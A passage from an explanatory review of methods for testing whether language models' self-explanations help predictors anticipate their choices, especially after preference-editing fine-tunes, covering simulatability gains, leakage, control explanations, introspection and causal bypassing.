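The Qwen3 models' explanations for the user were also more useful than their full reasoning, which was over five times as long. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found a clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and reasons given afterwards. Hong and Roth are the exception, having found a large advantage for step-by-step reasoning in reading comprehension.

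Six of the seven datasets ask for a prediction about the world, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Only the self-driving car dilemmas ask the model to choose between outcomes, and the NSG on them was just 6%. For six of the 18 models, including all four Gemma 3 models, explanations made predictions of their choices in these dilemmas significantly worse, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

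The dilemmas are closer to a test of preferences than the other datasets, so 6% is probably a better starting expectation for an edited model than 37%. An edited model could still score higher because its preferences are drawn at random. A predictor without an explanation will often guess them wrong, which leaves more errors for an accurate explanation to correct.

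## When the predictor is right without the explanation

In the example with 200 items, explanations raised the predictor's score on the diagnostic items from 30 to 66 out of 100. Those 36 extra correct guesses may not all come from the edited model's knowledge of its own preferences. An explanation can also help by revealing the answer, or because any sensible paragraph about flats would have helped. And where the predictor already expects the right choice, it will score well regardless of the explanation.

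### Prior knowledge

A predictor doesn't need an explanation if it would have made the same choice itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* measured this effect by having four language models predict the outputs of existing text classifiers, such as one that assigns short biographies to professions. The items were chosen to make each classifier wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score .5.

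Some predictors scored above .7 on several datasets when given only the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The classifier was right on half the items, so even a predictor that matched all of its correct outputs must also have matched at least 40% of its errors (.5 + .5 × .4 = .7). Presumably the same misleading biographies led both to the same wrong answers.

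Adding explanations changed the predictions very little. One method explained the classifier's "dentist" label with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another reported only that words such as "scholarship" and "professor" counted against it. Predictors averaged .712 with either method across the three professions compared. Explanations made the clearest difference on hard distinctions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors had less other information to use. The researchers can't tell whether the explanations contained little useful information or the predictors ignored them. They also tested only predictors of up to 15 billion parameters, without reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of the explanations.

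The experimenter can first show the predictor each held-out pair without the edited model's explanation, then show it again with the explanation. If the predictor is already accurate the first time and its guesses hardly change the second time, it may not need the explanations. An edit towards common human values, such as the one based on Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly, is likely to fail this check. An edit towards random preference weights is much less likely to fail it.

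An instruction in the prompt can't replace diagnostic items. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* told its predictors to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it, and the predictors' scores generally fell.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, tried to stop the predictor from relying on prior knowledge by asking yes-or-no questions without a correct answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. They point out that a calculus lesson would help someone predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus right, although the lesson contains no information about the model. GPT-4 predicted how likely each of two small models was to answer yes, after seeing ten similar questions with that model's answers, either with or without explanations.

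None of the four kinds of explanation improved the predictions on average. The researchers measured the error by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Adding the models' own written reasons left the error at .10 for one model and raised it from .08 to .10 for the other. Those models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about explanations from current models.

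To check the predictor, GPT-4, they replaced the language model with a formula that adds up five features with randomly drawn weights and turns the total into a probability of yes. Because they had written the formula, they could give GPT-4 a true explanation. GPT-4's error was .54 without an explanation, .30 with a vague description of what each feature did, and .16 with the weights. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, which makes it less likely that the predictor caused the poor results for the real models.

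An edited model with random attribute weights resembles that formula, since its choices roughly follow a weighted sum that nobody could guess. The experimenter can run the same check by giving the predictor the weights estimated from the edited model's choices. If this raises the score on the diagnostic items to 90, for example, the predictor can use an accurate explanation. If the score rises only to 50, the experimenter needs a better predictor before judging the edited model's explanations.

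### Leakage

Early prediction tests with free-text explanations had a more basic problem, because an explanation could help the predictor just by restating the model's answer. The predictor had to guess the answer to the same question the explanation was about. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a quiz question about runners who push themselves too hard. One option was "exhaustion", and the explanation was that such runners "are likely to be exhausted".

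To correct for this, they also had the predictor guess from the explanation alone, without the question. If it guessed correctly, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two results:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]-\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\right), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

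LAS stands for *leakage-adjusted simulatability*. The first bracket is 1 if the predictor correctly guesses the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ from the question $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat{e}_i$, and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is defined the same way, except that the predictor guesses from the question alone. The label $k_i$ is 1 for a leaking explanation and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations with label $k$.

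Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 100% on those 90 questions and falls from 70% to 50% on the other ten. The plain gain is 25 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is only (30 − 20)/2, or 5 points. The gap can be large in practice too. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor guessed 93.7% of one model's answers correctly when given its explanations, yet their LAS was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the predictor.

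Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. They estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on the quiz and 97% on the sentence task. But *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cautions that averaging the two groups may not correct for leakage when most explanations leak. In the example above, the ten non-leaking explanations determine half of the score, so changing the guess on one of them would move the score by 5 points.

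The predictor may also fail to notice a leak. When three of the researchers did the predictor's task on 600 items, they could guess the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that the predictor had marked as non-leaking. *RORA* (2024) reports that paraphrased answers can inflate LAS and similar scores. Its method finds the words that give the answer away, then trains an evaluator on edited examples so that the evaluator learns not to rely on those words.

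Chen and colleagues point out that asking about a different item removes the most obvious leak, since an explanation of one choice doesn't normally contain the answer to another. For the same reason, Mills and colleagues never showed their predictor an explanation of the test question. Other leaks are still possible, and a test of an edited model needs to define clearly what counts as one.

An explanation such as "I value quiet less than light" may determine the predictor's guess on dozens of pairs, but it is not a leak. The predictor still has to work out which flat is brighter and which is quieter, then apply the stated preference. If the explanation lets it do this, it has conveyed how the model decides, which is what the experimenter hopes to find.

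A predictor can follow the explanation "I pick the first option" without reading about either flat. The explanation might be true of a model with a strong habit of answering "A", but it would describe that habit rather than what the edit taught the model to prefer. If every pair is presented in both orders, the explanation is no better than guessing on pairs where the model picks the same flat both times, because it is right in exactly one of the two orders.

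An explanation that repeats the training data is harder to catch. Suppose the edited model, when asked for its reasons, lists twenty pairs of flats from its training and marks the chosen flat in each. A capable predictor could estimate the weights from this list and predict new choices well. This would show that the model has memorized its examples, but not that it can describe its preferences. The experimenter can search the explanations for training pairs and discard any that contain them. The experimenter can also measure how well the predictor does with twenty of the model's choices and no reasons, because an explanation that does no better than such a list adds nothing to it.

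The LAS is not much use for the flats because there are only two options. A predictor given "I value quiet less" but not the flats can only guess between A and B. About half of its guesses will be right by luck, and the formula will count the explanations in those cases as leaking. It is simpler to report the predictor's accuracy from the explanation alone. If that is close to 50%, the explanations don't reveal which letter was chosen.

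Even when an experiment tries to stop the predictor from using prior knowledge, an explanation can make that knowledge usable again. In a second set of experiments, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor couldn't rely on what it knew about surgeons. The paper also tested an explanation that deliberately left out how the classifier worked and stated only that it associated Class_0 with "surgeon". This explanation beat every real explanation method tested, because it revealed what the label meant and the predictor could then solve the task from its own knowledge. Hiding the class names in the explanations too wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym would reveal the same thing.

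The same could happen if an experimenter renamed daylight, quiet and area as attributes X, Y and Z. An explanation such as "X is the amount of daylight" would let the predictor use common sense again, which would improve its guesses on the ordinary items without revealing any of the model's weights. On the diagnostic items, though, it would probably make the guesses worse. Keeping the real names and relying on diagnostic items is therefore safer. If the names must be hidden, the experimenter should include an explanation that only translates them and check that the edited model's explanations lead to better predictions.

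### Explanations that another model could have written

An explanation may also help for reasons that have little to do with the model it came from. It might give the predictor more to think about, or remind the predictor of the earlier answer and so prevent an overreaction to a small change between items. If so, an explanation from another source should help just as much.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. If they hadn't matched the answers, the replacement would often have supported the opposite answer, so its misleading the predictor would have been unsurprising. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

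The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in all five families, by margins ranging from 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had joined recently, while Sonnet's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When a second question described an employee with longer service and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors guessed correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

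But these advantages are small. Explanations borrowed from other model families had an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own, so around nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. On the self-driving car dilemmas, the dataset closest to a test of preferences, the advantage was only 0.9 points.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer can't get from its inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage could come from hidden reasoning that only the model can read, but the Gemma models had an advantage without writing any. Other research gives reasons for caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that models have this kind of access on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably. In the experiments of *Can LLMs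 Introspect?* (2026), a simple linear classifier given only a numerical representation of the input did as well as the models.

The swap needs some changes for an edited model. Few other models would choose a small, noisy flat over a large, quiet one, so there may be hardly any that "gave the same answer". The experimenter can instead show another model the two flats and the edited model's choice, and ask for the likely reasons. This other model should be strong and should see everything the edited model saw. If the edited model had fifty of its earlier choices in the conversation when it explained itself, the other model also needs those fifty choices. Both models should write in the same format, or one may do better simply because the experimenter asked it for more detail.

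For comparison, the unedited model can explain the same choice. Giving its explanations to the predictor tests how far it would get with the old preferences, and they are similar to the edited model's in style and vocabulary. If the edited model's explanations don't lead to better predictions, that model may still be describing what it preferred before the edit. But explanations can change along with behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the original model's, even though the explanations used to train it had stayed the same.

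Shuffling explanations between models is an easier control to run. The experimenter should give the predictor a real explanation from another copy of the model, one that was edited towards different random weights but made the same choice on the explained pair. Such an explanation has the right length and tone, and may well mention unusual tastes, but they are not the tastes of the model being predicted. Shuffling one model's explanations among different pairs of flats would not work, because each would still describe the same preferences, and a good explanation should still help the predictor.

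In a *forced explanation*, a model has to justify the answer it didn't give. Forcing more than halved precision in Chen and colleagues' check, which shows that the predictors read the explanations and that bad ones lowered the score. But this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the normal explanations all argued for the right answer and the forced ones for the wrong answer, so any well-informed author could have produced a similar difference.

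### Comparing the controls on 100 diagnostic items

Suppose the experimenter repeats the test on the 100 diagnostic items with each of these replacements. The predictor receives the earlier pair of flats and the edited model's choice every time, and only the explanation changes.

| Explanation shown to the predictor | Correct guesses | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| The edited model's own | 66 | .51 |
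| The unedited model's | 27 | −.04 |
| Another model's | 48 | .26 |
| Shuffled, from copies with other weights | 33 | .04 |

The shuffled explanations add only three correct guesses, which could easily be luck. So the predictor gains almost nothing from reading a confident paragraph about flats or from a hint that the model's tastes are odd. It needs an explanation that fits this particular edit to do much better.

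The predictor guesses slightly less accurately with the unedited model's explanations than with none. For example, the unedited model might write that a bright home is worth a little noise, which suggests that noise is a drawback. The predictor makes 39 more correct guesses with the edited model's explanations than with the unedited model's, so the edited model can't simply be repeating its old preferences. If the experimenter had stopped here, nearly all of the 36-point gain would have looked like self-knowledge.

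This would be too generous, because the other model's explanations also raise the score, to 48, which is half of the gain, even though that model saw only the choice. It could infer that light matters more than area to the edited model, which gave up 35 square metres for six more hours of daylight. This inference is correct and useful, but a careful reader could have made it without asking the edited model anything.

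Suppose the predictor is right only with the edited model's explanation on 30 items and only with the other model's on 12, a difference of 18 correct guesses. The formula for paired guesses then gives a 95% interval of about 18 plus or minus 12 guesses. The advantage is probably real, but it could be as small as 6 guesses, and a firmer conclusion would take several hundred diagnostic items. The edited model should also be compared with the best of several other models, since a single weak comparison model would make its explanations look more special than they are.

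The experimenter can learn more by looking at which items make up the difference. Nothing in the earlier choice suggests that the edited model likes noise, because most people would put up with some noise for a much brighter flat. Suppose 40 of the 100 diagnostic items depend on this preference, and the predictor gets 26 of them right with the edited model's explanations but only 10 with the other model's. On the remaining 60 items, it gets 40 and 38 right. Then 16 of the 18 extra correct guesses come from the one preference that an outsider had no way to infer. This is much better evidence that the edited model reported something about itself than 18 extra correct guesses spread evenly over all the items would be.

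## What edited models report, and whether the report comes from the preference

No published study appears to have given a predictor free-text reasons from a preference-edited model. The closest evidence is the numerical reports that Plunkett and colleagues and Atkinson and colleagues collected. These reports can be used to estimate roughly how many choices a predictor would get right by trusting them.

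### How closely the reports match the choices

In Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment, the edited GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at .54 with the weights estimated from its choices (95% interval .47 to .62). For GPT-4o mini, the correlation was .50 (.42 to .59). Each correlation covers 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters.

The researchers asked the unedited models the same questions, and their reports correlated with the edited models' behavioural weights at only .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o mini. If the edited models had only been describing common-sense preferences that survived the edit, the unedited models' reports should have matched those weights about as well as the edited models' reports did. Training on choices alone therefore changed the models' reports about their preferences and made those reports more accurate.

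The reports were still far from perfect. Plunkett and colleagues cite about .80 as the highest correlation anyone has observed between people's reported and actual weights. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the estimated behavioural weights, which lowers the correlation even when a report is accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate reports can appear long after accurate choices do. They saved copies of Qwen3-32B, called checkpoints, during training and tested each one.

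| Qwen3-32B | Choices and target | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | .92 | .83 |

The choices improved modestly between the two checkpoints. The reports went from nearly useless to quite accurate, although no training example contained a request for a report.

The .83 is probably better than a typical result, because the researchers chose this training run partly for the accuracy of its reports. They tried 15 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the one with the highest average of the two correlations after 2,000 steps. With their default settings, the same model's reports only began to return to the moderate accuracy they had before the edit.

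Smaller models did worse. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 learned to choose well, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices, so predicting the choices from the reports would be less accurate than guessing at random. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this, though they have a tentative idea about where in the model the preferences are stored.

Size alone doesn't guarantee accurate reports either. The researchers repeated the edit on two sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, again with 15 combinations of settings. Only runs with the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, had both a correlation of at least .9 between choices and target and one of at least .8 between reports and choices. In every other run where the choices followed the target that well, the reports correlated with the choices at .3 or less. Gemma's reports either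 improved along with its choices or stayed poor, without the delay seen in Qwen.

Two edits can therefore look equally successful when judged by the model's choices and still produce very different reports. It makes sense to test reports from several training runs, and from several points in each run, before concluding that a model can't describe its new preferences.

### How many choices the reports would predict

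A correlation of .54 doesn't readily show how often a predictor would be right. Neither study converts its correlations into predicted choices, so the percentages below come from a separate calculation.

Suppose a predictor knows only the stated weights, $s$. It multiplies the difference between options A and B on each attribute by the stated weight, adds up the results and guesses A if the total is positive. This total is $s \cdot d$, where $d$ is the vector of attribute differences. The edited model instead chooses A if $b \cdot d$ is positive, where $b$ is its behavioural weights.

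We can picture $s$ and $b$ as two arrows with an angle $\theta$ between them. The cosine of this angle, $c$, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Only the part of $d$ that lies in the same plane as the two arrows affects either total. In that plane, $s \cdot d$ changes sign at the line perpendicular to $s$, and $b \cdot d$ changes sign at the line perpendicular to $b$. These two lines also cross at the angle $\theta$. They leave two wedges, each of angle $\theta$, in which the two totals have opposite signs and the guess is wrong. If $d$ is equally likely to point in any direction, it falls in one of these wedges with probability $2\theta/2\pi$, or $\theta/\pi$. The predictor is therefore right for a share of choices equal to

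$$1-\frac{\arccos c}{\pi}.$$

The table treats the correlations as if they were cosines. Its values for the unedited models show how well their reports would predict the edited models' choices.

| Source of the reports | Correlation with the edited model's weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unedited | .10 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, edited | .54 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini, unedited | −.01 | 50% |
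| GPT-4o mini, edited | .50 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, checkpoint 1000 | .25 | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, checkpoint 3000 | .83 | 81% |

A correlation only approximates the cosine, because it ignores the average of each set of weights. Suppose the target weights for flats are 70 for daylight, −40 for quiet and 10 for area, and a fully edited model reports 100, −10 and 40. Every number is 30 too high, so the correlation is 1. But the cosine is .89, and the report would predict about 85% of the choices.

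Subtracting the average makes little difference to Plunkett and colleagues' 500 weights if both sets average close to zero, as the random targets should. But pooling the characters can make the formula underestimate how often the predictor is right. Suppose a model reports its weights perfectly for half the characters and at random for the rest. The pooled correlation would be about .5, which the formula converts to 67% correct predictions. The true figure is 75%, because the predictor is right every time for half the characters and half the time for the others. Atkinson and colleagues calculate a correlation for each character and then average them, which can also hide differences between characters. Subtracting the average matters more in their case because each character has only five weights.

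The formula also assumes that the attributes vary independently and that the model always chooses the option with the higher score. The percentages would differ for real listings, where large flats may tend to be quiet, or for a set with many near-ties.

Even if these percentages are about right, getting simulatability gains from them requires subtracting the accuracy of a predictor that doesn't see the report. That predictor still sees an earlier choice, and it could expect the model to like whatever the chosen option had more of, which amounts to using the attribute differences in the earlier pair as rough weights. With five attributes and random preferences, the formula gives this method an accuracy of 63%, averaged over all the directions those differences could take. GPT-4o's reports alone would beat this by only about 5 points, while those from Qwen3-32B's later checkpoint would beat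 it by 18. Combining the report with the earlier choice could give better predictions. A predictor that relied on common sense instead of the earlier choice would start closer to 50%, so the report could improve its accuracy more.

### Accurate reports that don't come from the preference

A report is *grounded* if it comes from the same internal preference that drives the model's choices, and a report can be accurate without being grounded. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain how this could happen in experiments like these. Researchers usually test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too. But training might change the report directly, not through the state, which Morris and Plunkett call *causal bypassing*.

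Fine-tuning a model on thousands of choices in favour of noisy flats adjusts many of its parameters at once. Some of these changes might make it pick noisy flats, while others lead it to describe itself as someone who enjoys a lively street. The description would be true, but the model wouldn't be giving it *because* it prefers noise. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to seek or avoid risk and found that the models could report this tendency. They also raised the possibility that the tendency and the report were "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in Morris and Plunkett).

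Even if a model learns Macbeth's tastes only as facts about him, its report can still come from the preference. If the model also uses these facts to choose for Macbeth, its choices and its report have the same source. The report bypasses the preference only if the choices depend on something else.

A predictor can't tell a report grounded in the preference from a separately learned self-description, because both lead to the same correct guesses on held-out items. The difference would show up if the model's choices later changed. If further training made the model prefer quiet flats again, a grounded report should change too, but a model with a separately learned self-description might still say it loves noise. Morris and Plunkett argue that grounded reports are also more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a self-description for each one.

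A partial edit is one way to look for bypassing. The half-edited model from the earlier example has weights of 45 for daylight, −5 for quiet and 45 for area, while its training examples followed weights of 70, −40 and 10. If it reports 70, −40 and 10, the report probably comes from the pattern in the examples rather than from the model's own preferences. A report of 45, −5 and 45 would be better evidence of grounding, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because training might also have moved a separate self-description halfway.

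*Introspective Coupling* made a similar comparison with models trained on explanations of their original behaviour, and their behaviour drifted during that training. On held-out items where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the models' explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for following hints, 82% for judging people's conduct and 63% for refusing requests. The models can't have simply memorised the explanations they saw. However, the effect disappeared without a training penalty that kept their behaviour close to the original. A preference edit changes behaviour on purpose and usually includes no explanations, so the result may not carry over to preference-edited models.

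Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that avoided causal bypassing, Lindsey's from 2025. He added a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Morris and Plunkett reasoned that a pattern representing capital letters has nothing to do with being injected, so it shouldn't directly cause a model to report an injection.

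A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post objected that the pattern might incline the model to talk about capital letters, and that answering "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model could discuss a concept of its choice even if it answered "no", and got similar results. The commenter accepted this as decent evidence but not proof, and Morris and Plunkett added a note that the experiment might not avoid the problem.

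Such an experiment would be even harder to run on a preference. Any intervention that makes a model prefer noisy flats could also make it more inclined to mention noise, and the researchers couldn't easily tell which effect had produced the report.

### Whether an outsider could do as well

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report can be caused by the state it describes and still not be introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The fever causes the person to correctly report it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less.

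They tested this with a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when it had asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none did better than chance.

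This result doesn't reveal much about preference edits, because sampling temperature is applied to a model's output and the model may have no internal trace of it. But the standard is demanding for edited models too. Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 one-letter answers per character to estimate weights that correlated with the target at .92. The stated weights, which correlated with those estimates at .83, were averages over 24 longer replies. An outsider who can ask for choices therefore seems to learn the preferences more accurately, and from less text, than one who asks for reports. Reports would have the advantage where choices are rare or difficult to collect, which is also where people would most want to rely on reports.

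### Where the model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their models for evidence that the reports come from the preference. Qwen3-32B passes text through a stack of 64 layers, and the adapter that holds the edit makes small changes in each. They switched off these changes in more and more layers and measured the effect on choices and reports. Checkpoint 3000, whose reports were accurate, responded five or six layers earlier than checkpoint 1000. The researchers suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers that can already verbalise things to use it.

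To test this idea, the researchers controlled where Qwen3-14B could store its preferences by choosing which of its 40 layers to train. Its reports were poor when they trained all 40 but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, and its choices still followed the target fairly well (.75 or higher). Training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated or negatively related to the choices, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer parameters. This is stronger evidence than the difference between checkpoints, because the researchers decided where the edit went. They speculate that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gave negatively correlated reports because they stored preferences only in the later, less accessible layers.

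A model could store a preference early and still base its report on something else. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the edit. They froze checkpoints 1000 and 3000 and trained a small extra adapter on top of each, using the same examples of one new character's choices. They kept 32 such pairs of models. In each pair, both models chose well, but only the one built on checkpoint 3000 reported its preferences accurately.

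They then used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to its output. They turned each small adapter up from off to fully on in seven steps. They used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part, to divide the resulting change among the parts. They did this separately for choices and reports, then took the cosine between the two lists of scores for each model. A cosine of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks.

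The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 (95% interval .16 to .36). Layer 38 was the most important layer for reports in both groups. It was also the most important for choices in the accurate reporters, but layer 49 was the most important for choices in the inaccurate ones.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. In the accurate reporters, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore a given share of that effect. One would expect this if the choices and reports drew on a shared preference, and it is harder to explain if training had instilled them separately.

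The scores overlap too much to classify a single model with confidence. Their standard deviation was .26 among the accurate reporters and .10 among the inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of .18 would misclassify about 27% of the accurate reporters and 16% of the inaccurate ones. A score well above .3 would be good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, since few inaccurate reporters would score that high. A low score is much less informative. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a case of causal bypassing, in which a model's reports are accurate but don't come from the preference they describe.

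A bigger problem is that all the models with accurate reports were built on checkpoint 3000 and all those with inaccurate reports on checkpoint 1000. The difference in similarity might reflect something else that changed between the two checkpoints. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within checkpoint 1000, where the accuracy of reports varied widely between characters. Characters with more accurate reports had higher similarity, but the correlation was only .197 (95% interval .006 to .375). Comparing many pairs of checkpoints from separate training runs would be a better test.

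*Introspective Coupling* found a related pattern by swapping internal activations between prompts. Swaps that changed a model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was .89 in a model trained with a penalty on behavioural drift and .527 in one trained without it. Both models had learned to give explanations, and some correlation would be expected anyway because the prompt for the explanation contains the original question.

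### Tools that read activations

If a model's own account can't be trusted, a predictor might instead use tools that describe the model's internal activations. *Would this change your answer?* tested three such tools on ordinary models with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

CHIVE collects many responses from a model, and a second model looks for surprising behaviour in them. The second model then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called "randomNum", which took the inputs "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma was wrong about the range of numbers the function returned. When the second model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused it.

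The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. For each of 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and estimated, with or without one of three tools, the probability that the claim was true. One tool answers questions about activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labelled features.

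| Information available to Opus 4.8 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The exchange alone | .814 |
| With answers to questions about activations | .810 |
| With descriptions of activations | .808 |
| With labelled features | .812 |

None of the tools helped, including when the predictor was GPT-5.5, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. The descriptions lowered its AUROC from .793 to .654. The predictors used the tools' output and sometimes changed a wrong prediction to a correct one, but misleading output cancelled out these improvements. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but a language model judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

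Reading a model's activations may not be enough to verify its explanation for choosing a flat. A tool may well show that the model represents noise while it chooses, but the prompt gives the noise level of both flats, so the model would presumably represent it even if noise didn't influence the choice.

The result doesn't contradict Atkinson and colleagues' test, which compares the parts of a model that affect two tasks without describing what those parts represent. Similar tools have helped in earlier experiments on models fine-tuned to have hidden quirks. The CHIVE researchers think this is because narrow fine-tuning often leaves unusual content in the activations that isn't in the prompt. A preference edit is also narrow fine-tuning, so the tools might work better on an edited model than they did here. But a preference for noisy flats may leave little unusual content to find when every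 prompt already mentions noise.

In a post announcing *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), the researchers say that most of the behaviours were fairly simple and that the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as merely suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

### What training on CHIVE's experiments added

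The researchers also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Each model trained on more than 36,000 claims. Both became much better at judging new claims, with AUROCs within .03 of Opus 4.8's, which judged the same claims from the exchanges alone.

The improvement carried over to a task outside the training. Users asked the models whether someone in a Reddit post had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The models then predicted whether their verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still rarely answered yes, doing so in 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in none of those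 where it hadn't.

These models could have learned to predict themselves without any special access to their own workings. To check this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B that they had used to train Qwen3-8B itself. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when the models swapped roles. Each model seems to have learned how the other behaves from the training data. It is unclear how general this is, because an earlier study of the same two models found that they had an advantage in predicting themselves when the questions concerned only planted hints.

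The same comparison would be useful for preference edits. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on identical examples, so an experimenter could check whether GPT-4o's reports match its choices better than GPT-4o mini's reports do. The most informative preference weights would be those that differ between the two models after training. If GPT-4o's reports reflected only the training examples, they would not reflect these differences.

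### From numerical weights to free text

The evidence on edited models' reports comes from one narrow setup, in which fictional characters weigh five named attributes and the model reports its preferences as numbers. Explanations in prose differ from numerical reports in several ways, not all of which make the task harder.

The numerical prompt lists the attributes, so the model only has to give each one a number. When the model writes freely, it has to decide what to mention, and it could leave out an attribute such as noise even if it would have given it the right weight when asked. In *Would this change your answer?*, models' free-text explanations didn't help predictors before any training in explaining themselves. Those explanations may also have left out relevant causes, since the behaviours had many possible ones, but those models had no preference edit.

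Losing the exact numbers should matter less. Suppose the fully edited model writes that it likes daylight, noise and space, without saying how much. A predictor could treat this as weights of 100 for daylight, −100 for quiet and 100 for area. The cosine between these weights and the target of 70, −40 and 10 is .85, so by the earlier formula the predictor would get about 83% of random pairs right. That is slightly better than the 81% for Qwen3-32B's numerical reports, although the flats have only three attributes. Getting the direction of every preference right therefore matters more than precise numbers, at least on random pairs. Not knowing the strengths would still cause errors on pairs that set one preference against another.

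Prose can also express preferences that five numbers can't, such as a dislike of noise only in large flats. A numerical report would have to give noise a single weight. Atkinson and colleagues largely excluded such cases when comparing accurate and inaccurate reporters, because they kept only models whose choices closely followed a weighted sum.

An experimenter could ask the same edited model for a numerical report and a prose report, in separate conversations that contain no choices. Another model, also without seeing any choices, would convert the prose into approximate weights. The experimenter would then compare these weights and the numerical report with the weights estimated from the edited model's choices. If the numerical report is accurate but the prose isn't, the model can report its preferences when the prompt lists the attributes, but doesn't do so otherwise. If both are accurate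 but the prose still doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy, the problem is probably the predictor or the choice of items.

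## What a low score can mean, and whether training can raise it

If the edited model's explanations barely improve the predictor's guesses on the diagnostic items, or make them worse, the explanations may be wrong. But the model may also have chosen inconsistently, the edit may have only partly worked, or the predictor may have failed to use a good explanation. These other causes are worth checking first, because each can make an accurate explanation score poorly.

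### Inconsistent choices

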